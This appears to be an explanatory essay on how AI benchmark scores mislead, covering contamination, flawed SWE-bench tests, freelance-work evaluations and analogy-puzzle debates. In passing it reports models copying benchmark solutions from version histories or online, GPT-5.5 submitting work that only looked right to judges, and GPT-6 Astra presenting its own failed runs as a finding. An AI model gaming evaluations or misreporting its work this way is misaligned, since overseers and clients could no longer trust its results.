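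To find out how common such equivalents are, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish in full. They covered all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the pre-training data. A program turned each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A language model then judged whether samples of the closest matches were equivalent to the test items.

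They found equivalents of every task in MBPP, a test of beginner-level Python programming, and of about three quarters of the test problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. Olmo 3's developers had made strong efforts to filter out duplicates, but the reinforcement learning data still contained exact copies of about half of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, one of the benchmarks they used to evaluate the model.

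Olmo 3's ZebraLogic scores at different training stages give a rough idea of how much the exact copies could have contributed. The model scored 18% after its first round of training on example answers. It scored 28.4% after a second stage, where the researchers found no copies in the data, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning, where the data included the copies. More than two thirds of the rise therefore came before the stage with the copies.

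Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether equivalents in the data raise scores, since finding them there does not show that they do. They trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, either exact copies or new versions with the same content, and then tested it on both halves. For MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a program generates from a plan of clues and conclusions, they wrote new stories from the same or nearly the same plans. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, supplied worked solutions. They also tested each version of Olmo 3 on a related benchmark to see whether any improvement carried over.

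| Benchmark | Further training | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | New stories, altered plans | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded puzzles | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
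| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Equivalent tasks | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Olmo 3's score on the other half of MuSR rose by as much as 22 points. It had not trained on those mysteries or any equivalents, so memory cannot explain the gain. Yet its score on True Detective, another set of mystery puzzles, barely changed. Olmo 3 seems to have learned something specific to MuSR's mysteries, such as what kind of clue tends to identify the murderer.

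### Between memory and general ability

Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. The model does better on new items from the same benchmark, which memorisation alone could not explain, but gains little on other tests of the same ability. Held-out items from that benchmark therefore cannot reveal shallow generalisation. The model did get better at MuSR mysteries, but people usually take a higher MuSR score as evidence of better multi-step reasoning in general.

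Olmo 3 scores close to the guessing rate on True Detective, which weakens the evidence that nothing carried over, because the puzzles may be too hard for it to show a modest improvement. The worked solutions came from a much stronger model, so part of the gain may come from Olmo 3 imitating how that model works through a mystery.

The programming results do not fit the pattern. Training on exact copies of half the MBPP tasks raised the score on that half by 16.6 points and had little effect on the other half, as one would expect from memorisation. Training on equivalent tasks raised the scores on both halves by a similar amount, and raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Each of these scores has a standard error of between 3 and 4 points, so the size of the gains is uncertain. Still, the equivalent tasks apparently taught the model something about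 programming that also helped on a second benchmark. The ZebraLogic results differ again, because rewording the puzzles removed most of the benefit, and half of the puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data.

These experiments used a high concentration of duplicates. To try a realistic amount, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are equivalent to any given MBPP task. They then trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, with 500 of them replaced by equivalents of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. After ten passes through the data, these models did better on the other 125 mysteries than models trained without the equivalents, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained without the equivalents fell from 57.4% to 51.0% in the second half of its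 training.

The researchers consider their rate conservative because the model that judged the matches missed some equivalents, but the rate may be too high. They used a version of MBPP with 257 tasks, so at that rate about a tenth of all the training examples would be equivalent to some MBPP task, unless many examples match several tasks at once. That is possible, because beginners' programming tasks overlap a great deal. Such overlap is less plausible for murder mysteries, and the search found no equivalents of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The experiment therefore shows how an MBPP-like level of soft contamination would affect MuSR scores, but no model is known to have had that much MuSR contamination.

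Closed models could have either more soft contamination than Olmo 3 or less. Their training sets are larger, and some developers deliberately generate rewordings of existing text, both of which would tend to increase it. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against treating Olmo 3 as unusually contaminated just because its training data are public. They also stress that their results show part of the progress on benchmarks to be shallow, not illusory.

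Some people respond that shallow generalisation does not matter, because developers can train a model on every kind of task that people commonly need. This is a reasonable answer for a company that wants routine programs written, but not for someone who uses the score to predict how the model will handle a kind of task the developers did not foresee.

### Benchmarks with secret questions

If leaked questions were the main reason for rising scores, benchmarks that keep their questions secret should stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined this for 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models. To measure this, they take the best score *s*₁, the fifth-best score *s*₅ and the number of questions *n*, and calculate

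*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

The saturation index is *e* to the power −*R*². It approaches 1 as the gap between the models shrinks relative to the uncertainty in their scores, and values of 0.7 or more count as high. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%. On a test with 400 questions, *R* is 0.42 and the index is 0.84, so the test counts as saturated. With the same scores on 10,000 questions, *R* is 0.94 and the index is 0.41.

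By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and the secret ones were about as saturated as the public ones. Larger tests were less saturated, though the example shows that this partly follows from the formula. Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend could be due to chance.

This is weak evidence against the idea that leaked test questions explain most of the convergence among the top models, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were secret. Even if secrecy halved the risk of saturation, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least two of the four secret benchmarks were saturated. The index also measures only how close the best models' scores are to each other, not how far those scores have risen or why.

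Soft contamination weakens the inference further, because the training data can include similar problems even when the test questions are secret. In the MuSR experiment, training on equivalents of half the mysteries raised scores on the other half by about 10 points, and the same could happen with secret questions of a familiar type. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test format even if no question leaks, though they say they cannot identify the cause from their data. Real improvement in the models would also saturate both secret and public tests.

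### Python for a model from 1930

A model can hardly have been trained for a test if its training texts are older than the test's subject. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights, on English books, newspapers, patents and other texts from before 1931, and a second model of the same design on modern web text. The two models did similarly well at basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on questions of knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 removed about half of the overall gap.

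Levine and colleagues tested several pairs of such models on HumanEval, after showing them a few Python functions as examples. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. The models trained on old text did far worse than their modern counterparts, though they improved slowly with more training. Every correct program they wrote was either one line long or a small change to one of the examples.

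The best of these successes involved a shift cipher. The prompt contained a program that encodes messages with a shift of 5, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the program but changed the plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but in 100 attempts a model could also make that one-character change by luck. Knowing how many attempts succeeded would help to decide between these explanations.

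Levine and colleagues call such models free of contamination by construction, which is a little too strong. Old books can have modern introductions, and digital archives sometimes give the wrong date, so modern text can pass the date filter. The model talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Leaked history would not help a model write Python, but the same gaps could let through a text about computing.

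Another check is how much harder it is for such models to predict text from after their cut-off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several of them by the number of bits they need to encode each byte of text. For talkie, the figure rises from 1.14 for text from before its cut-off to 1.61 for later text, or 41%. For a model with a 1913 cut-off, it rises by 30%. A smaller increase could mean that a model generalises better, but it could also mean that later text leaked into its training data or that it predicts older text poorly.

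With more examples, talkie learned considerably more. *talkie-1930-coder*, by the developer ricdomolm, describes training it on 100,000 records of AI systems repairing software and testing it on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. Talkie solved 20 tasks on average, or 4.5%. Its twin, which had started from modern web text that includes computer code, solved about 26 after the same training. Both scores are very low, and a harder or easier test might separate the two models more. But most of what either model could do on these tasks evidently came from the 100,000 examples, and talkie learned from them nearly as well as its twin, even though its earlier training text included almost nothing written after 1930.

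## Software engineering tests and paid work

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the usual measure of how well AI systems write software. Its 500 problems are real bugs and requests from working projects, and talkie solved 4.5% of them. Memorisation and badly designed tests have both affected the benchmark's scores, sometimes on the same task.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws on 12 open-source Python projects. Users of such a project report a fault or ask for a change in a post called an issue, and a programmer responds with a set of changes to the code, called a pull request. Many pull requests include tests, which are short programs that run the code and check the result. Each benchmark task pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a fix without seeing the tests.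 The benchmark software then runs two sets of tests, those that the old code failed and those that it passed. The model completes the task only if its fix passes every test in both sets.

The programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, so the tests can depend on details missing from the issue. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers assigned to each, to remove the unfair ones. OpenAI kept 500 tasks, which became SWE-bench Verified.

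### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

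The 82 flawed tasks are 59.4% of the 138 that OpenAI audited, but only 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Many reports, including The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, wrongly gave 59.4% as the flawed share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked the 138 because a strong model kept failing them, so tests that reject correct fixes should be much rarer among the other 362. The opposite flaw, a test so lenient that a poor fix passes, would mostly occur among those 362, which the audit did not cover.

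In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the fix. One of these tasks was to fix pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program, because it ignored the type labels in the code. The original programmer put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests load this function by name, although the issue does not mention it. A working fix that uses another name therefore fails before the tests check anything.

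In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide, checking for things the issue had not requested. In one example, a function in the mathematics library SymPy for solving equations with remainders missed the solution 0. The original pull request fixed this fault and two others. The benchmark's description covers only the missing 0, but its tests cover all three faults, so models often fixed the described fault and failed on the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

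### A name the task never gave

One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task's tests use a new parameter, or named setting, called `edit_only`, but the issue does not specify that name. A programmer who added the same feature but called the parameter `editing_only` would fail the task with a working solution, because Python would stop with an error when the test tried to use `edit_only`.

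GPT-5.2 supplied the right name, `edit_only`. Its written reasoning describes the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did introduce it in version 4.1. The model had evidently trained on Django's release notes or something similar. Knowing a toolkit's later versions is useful in ordinary work, but here that knowledge included part of the answer. OpenAI came to suspect contamination because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible.

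OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark, trying different approaches over 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced a Django fix down to the line numbers. Given a fragment of a description, GPT-5.2 produced the new line of code correctly but placed it slightly too early in the program, where it would turn away some legitimate users. Opus recited old lines that the fix deletes. Every model can read the old code when taking the benchmark, so this example shows that Opus had trained on the project but is weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

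OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. The audit's examples support the claim that contamination exists, but the audit gives no count, so it does not show how many points any model gained from memorization.

Narrow and wide tests lower scores, while memory raises them. Suppose two models can each fix 90% of the 418 tasks in which the audit found no flaw, which is 376 tasks. The first model fails all 82 flawed tasks and scores 75.2%. The second remembers enough names to pass 31 of them and scores 81.4%. Both scores understate how often the models can fix a fairly described fault, and the six-point difference between them comes entirely from memory. That difference is as large as the improvement in the best score over the previous six months. Memory can also help real models on the sound tasks, in which case a score may be too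 high overall. Readers cannot tell from the total score alone which effect is larger.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The first leading models tested on it solved only 23.3% of its 731 public tasks, when the best scores on the older benchmark were around 75%. This difference does not measure how much of the older score came from memory, because SWE-bench Pro was also designed to have longer and more realistic tasks, and even a model that had memorised nothing would do worse on those. Measuring contamination would require new tasks that are as hard as the old ones, like the problems Scale AI commissioned to match GSM8K.

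In February, OpenAI questioned models about the new benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found fewer and milder cases of contamination than in the older benchmark. No model recited a complete fix. This gave some reason to think the new benchmark was cleaner, but that advantage may not have lasted. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-bench Pro score.

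One day after OpenAI's recommendation, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. In many of them, the tests hardly checked the requested feature. In one task, the model must let people register on a website with an invitation but no email address, yet both tests supply an email address. In another, the original programmer made a mistake, and the benchmark copied the tests that went with it. The model must write an operator that reports whether a value is absent from a list. The number 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return "true", but a solution passes the test only if it returns "false".

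OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the 731), and a separate group of engineers, five for each task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Nobody in this audit reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share could be higher.

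By then the best score had reached 80.3%, which is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests are too lenient. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents in 4.1%. A model that passed all of these and every sound task, but no others, would score about 75% by the engineers' count or 77% by the agents'. The best model must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks whose tests or instructions the auditors considered unfair. It might have remembered the missing details, or guessed them from the style of the surrounding code, which is a real skill. The auditors may also have been too harsh.

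Models may also copy solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Agents with web access have also sometimes recognised a benchmark and found its answers online.

Ganhotra argues that developers should publish an audit with every benchmark score, including a second score based only on the tasks that passed the audit. OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot calculate that second score for either benchmark.

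### Fixes that maintainers would accept

Even a flawless set of tests checks only part of what a project needs from a fix. Maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, also care whether other people can read the code and whether it might break something the tests don't cover. The research organisation METR recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified and asked them to review fixes much as they normally would.

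METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) covers 296 fixes that five models from 2024 and 2025 wrote for 95 tasks. The maintainers who reviewed the fixes did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. METR's figures imply that the models passed the automated tests on about 56% of the tasks on average, but the maintainers would have accepted their fixes on only about 21%.

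Part of the gap is due to the maintainers. When METR gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted at the time, they approved only 68%. Dividing the models' acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for this reduces the gap from 35 percentage points to 24. After that adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

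The adjustment may overstate the gap, because some maintainers could have recognised the human fixes, which would make the baseline too high. The models also had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

The maintainers' reasons matter more for judging the models' ability than the overall rate. Some fixes did not resolve the fault or broke other code, so the automated tests had overstated that ability. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A model that writes such a fix can repair the fault but may not be able to write code that a project wants to keep. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, fixes mostly moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. METR thinks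 better instructions could solve many of these problems, and does not regard the gap as a fundamental limit on the models. All five models are now old, and the rate for current ones could be very different.

METR's study found fewer wrongly rejected fixes than OpenAI's results might suggest, but the two measured different things. OpenAI found that more than half of the often-failed tasks had tests that could reject a working fix, while METR counted fixes good enough to merge. Maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and would have accepted a rejected fix for only one task. A model can submit a poor fix to a task with unfair tests, and a working fix can fall short of a maintainer's standards. With only 27 tasks, the true share of such tasks could also be as high as about one in five.

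### Real freelance projects

Other kinds of paid work often have no equivalent of a software test. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for clients on the freelance platform Upwork. The work includes product design, architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files the professional started with and the finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

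An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

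In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but when almost everything fails, two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The low scores are still believable because many failures were obvious. Agents delivered corrupted files in 17.6% of cases and incomplete work in 35.7%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

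Scores have since risen quickly. The table combines the original result with results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
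| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

Some of the early improvement came from a better harness. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety provided a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The original 2.5% therefore partly reflected the conditions of the test. But the harness cannot explain everything, since these three models worked under similar conditions and still differed by a factor of two and a half. (Fable 5 did have a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run.)

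GDPval, another test of paid work, produced very different results in 2025. Experts write its tasks privately, which makes it less likely that models have already trained on them, and trained reviewers grade the answers as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues describe the results as close to human parity on tasks such as writing, web research and administration, in the same period that the best agent passed six freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. These results are compatible because GDPval covers tasks that many professions share, while the Remote Labor Index consists of complete projects, many of which require drawings, sound or three-dimensional models. As with other questions of construct validity, the label "real work" fits both tests but doesn't predict how well a model will score on them.

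### What a sale would show

A success on the Remote Labor Index is hard to explain by memorisation. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 projects private, and none of the project descriptions can be found with a search engine. Parts of the finished work for a few projects are online, so the researchers block the agents from those websites. Cues in the wording are also little help, because the agent has no answer options to choose between and must produce new work, such as a ring design, a soundtrack or a working chart.

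AI systems can also take a different kind of shortcut by producing work that only looks right to the judges. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed, which someone could notice only by opening the model. Judges in the original study spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each piece of work. As the obvious failures disappear, judges will need more time or expertise to find the remaining ones.

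Automated judges are worse at this than people. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched that of the human judges. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. GDPval's automated grader has a similar but smaller weakness. It agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

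Success in paid work also doesn't show how far a model's ability extends. Clients order many logos, voice-overs and product pictures, so a developer can train a model on thousands of similar jobs without obtaining the private ones. This would be the same kind of practice as soft contamination. Only testing the model on a type of project absent from its training data could show whether its ability extends further.

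The range of work is also narrower than "remote labour" suggests, because Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. Within the range they covered, the models' success rate did not fall as projects took people longer. In mid-2026 the models still could not do some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as writing down music from a recording or trying out a video game, but they finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Fable 5.2's chance of succeeding at a particular job can therefore be higher or lower than its overall rate of 41.3%.

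Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found similar unevenness in its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that the group does regularly and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those that called for judgement. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

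A person would have had to correct the models' work on every one of these tasks before Epoch could use it, so a score of 65% does not mean that the models could do 65% of the work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest, met Epoch's standard for employees. But the remaining tasks are a selective sample. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average score could stay the same while models take over more of the work.

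## Letter analogies, sudden jumps and the Tower of Hanoi

A model can add a working feature to Django and still fail the task because it named a parameter `editing_only`, even though the required name has little to do with programming. Psychologists who study infants and animals often have to deal with such incidental demands, since their subjects cannot explain what they know. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone recommends that AI researchers use these psychologists' methods to distinguish a system's competence from its test performance, which also depends on memory, attention and how the system has to respond.

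Babies who drop their toys may not know that unsupported objects fall, or they may just have poor control of their hands. To find out which, psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which an object sometimes floated with nothing under it. The infants stared longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them. Looking requires no skill with the hands, so this test revealed knowledge that the infants' clumsiness had hidden.

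Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made the vocal tract a much less plausible explanation.

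Based on such cases, Firestone recommends that researchers give the machine the limits that people have, give people the limits that the machine has, or design a different version of the task for each. All three approaches guard against low scores caused by the test itself. Researchers must still decide which of a test's demands are part of the ability and which are obstacles, and most of the disputes below are about that decision.

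### The letter after k

In one kind of puzzle, the letters a b c d become a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter has moved on by one. For *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) wrote new puzzles of this kind with six different rules and gave them to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 did better on average, and it also matched or beat students on most of the other analogy tests. The researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems, although nobody had trained it to do so.

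Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that similar puzzles are available on the web. They put the alphabet in a random order and printed it above each puzzle. The first eight letters were x y l k w b f z, and the next seven were t n j r q a h.

In this alphabet, w comes after k, so the rule from the first puzzle changes x y l k into x y l w. The same rule changes t n j r into t n j q. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet by mistake would answer t n j s. In a harder version, the last letter moves forward two places, so x y l k becomes x y l b and t n j r becomes t n j a.

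On the harder version, GPT-3 got less than 10% right for four of the six rules, while students did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 held up on the other two rules, removing a repeated letter and sorting the letters into order. Both can be solved using only letters already in the puzzle.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, also found that GPT models did worse with shuffled alphabets. Their larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy hardly depended on the alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. On puzzles that combined several complications, both people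 and models did badly, and the difference between them shrank.

### Counting, code and room to write

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet had added an unrelated demand. In their view, a solver has to work out each letter's position in the list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. Without being told to, it used them to look up the letters' positions. Its error counts imply that it solved 40 of 60 puzzles with a step of one place and 30 of 60 with a step of two. Its performance was not significantly different from people's, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than people.

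GPT-4's results on puzzles that extended a sequence by a step of two support their explanation. In nine of ten attempts, it did not use code to measure the step, wrongly treated the step as one, and failed. In the other attempt, it used code and got the answer right.

But the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than their ability to count. The one without code had instructions to give only the answer, while the one with code usually reasoned at some length before answering. Either the counting or the reasoning could have raised the score. The obvious missing test would let GPT-4 write out its reasoning without using code.

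Lewis and Mitchell reject the idea that the puzzles require counting. They argue that a solver needs to know only that w comes after k, not that k is the fourth letter and w the fifth. They had also tested models on this directly, and GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, even in shuffled alphabets, and the preceding letter at least 97% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore do the step that was supposed to be too hard for it, at least in puzzles that move by one letter.

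That does not quite refute Webb and colleagues, because finding one letter on request is easier than finding several while solving a puzzle and keeping track of a rule, without writing anything down first. Many people can multiply single digits but fail to multiply 47 by 86 in their heads. The evidence fits a model that had the component skills but could not reliably combine them without writing out the steps.

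Lewis and Mitchell also tested digit matrices, in which nine cells follow a pattern and the solver fills in the empty one. The empty cell was always at the bottom right in the original test. When they put it elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. This result is harder to explain away, because GPT-4 could identify where the gap was and the task doesn't involve counting letters. Its success on the original test evidently depended largely on the gap's usual position.

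Code may also make the shuffled puzzles easier. Once a program replaces the letters with their positions, x y l k and x y l w become 1 2 3 4 and 1 2 3 5, a familiar pattern. GPT-4's success with code is therefore weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar orders than it first seems. But GPT-4 thought of the conversion without help, and turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one is much of what people mean by reasoning by analogy.

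Tests of newer models have largely settled whether AI systems can solve these puzzles. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five models on 1,200 puzzles from the same benchmark.

| Model | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
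| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People had averaged 51.5% with a step of two. Long and colleagues do not report whether the models could run code. The puzzles have also been public for years, so GPT-5.4 may have trained on them. Its score also depended on how much it reasoned. On the low-effort setting, it scored 89.3% with a step of one. GLM-5.3's result shows that the puzzles are still not easy for every recent model.

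The comparison with people needs some care, because the "correct" answer is the one the researchers had in mind. Suppose that x k l y w becomes x y l k w in the shuffled alphabet. The intended rule is to sort the letters, which turns h r q a j into j r q a h. But a person could just as well notice that the second and fourth letters have changed places, and answer h a q r j. In one of Lewis and Mitchell's studies, 39% of people's errors followed a valid alternative rule. A score of 97% therefore partly measures agreement with the researchers about which rule is best, and a person who scores 50% may have found a sensible rule for far more than half of the problems.

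### How scoring can produce a jump

Scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Such abilities both worried and excited people because nobody could predict them by extending the trend from smaller models.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and his co-authors argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has *L* steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the task counts as solved only when every step is right, the model solves it with probability *p* to the power *L*.

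| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

If each row is a larger model than the one above, the first model solves almost none of the 20-step problems and the fourth solves most of them, although accuracy per step rose only from 80% to 99%. Someone who scored the individual steps would have seen the improvement coming. By the same formula, a model has an even chance of completing a task whose length is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Cutting the error rate to a tenth, from 1% to 0.1%, therefore makes that task ten times as long, from 69 steps to 693.

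This explains why a curve can bend sharply, but the resulting ability may still be real. A 20-digit product with 19 correct digits is still wrong, and a person who needs the answer is right to score it as all or nothing. Partial credit can also mislead. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model could earn some credit without doing long multiplication.

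*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that smoother measures remove some sudden jumps but not others. For example, copies of a model trained with different random seeds can fall into two groups, one that can do a task and one that cannot. The average score over many copies may then rise gradually with model size, because a growing share of them can do the task, even though any single copy improves suddenly.

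*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a cleaner counterexample. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, processes text in a series of layers, and one with too few layers cannot solve a certain retrieval problem at all. Sudden thresholds can therefore exist however the results are scored. This does not show that the jumps in large language models have the same cause, and researchers have to rescore each jump to find out.

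### The Illusion of Thinking

By the same formula, lengthening a task can make an ability disappear suddenly, just as small gains per step can make one appear suddenly. That possibility is central to the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple that newspapers reported as evidence that AI systems cannot really reason.

Apple's researchers wanted to avoid the contamination of public mathematics tests. Models had done worse on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, while people had done better, a possible sign of contamination. The researchers instead used four puzzles whose size they could vary, and checked every move with a program. Most of the tests compared models that write out their reasoning before answering with versions that answer directly. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and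 DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

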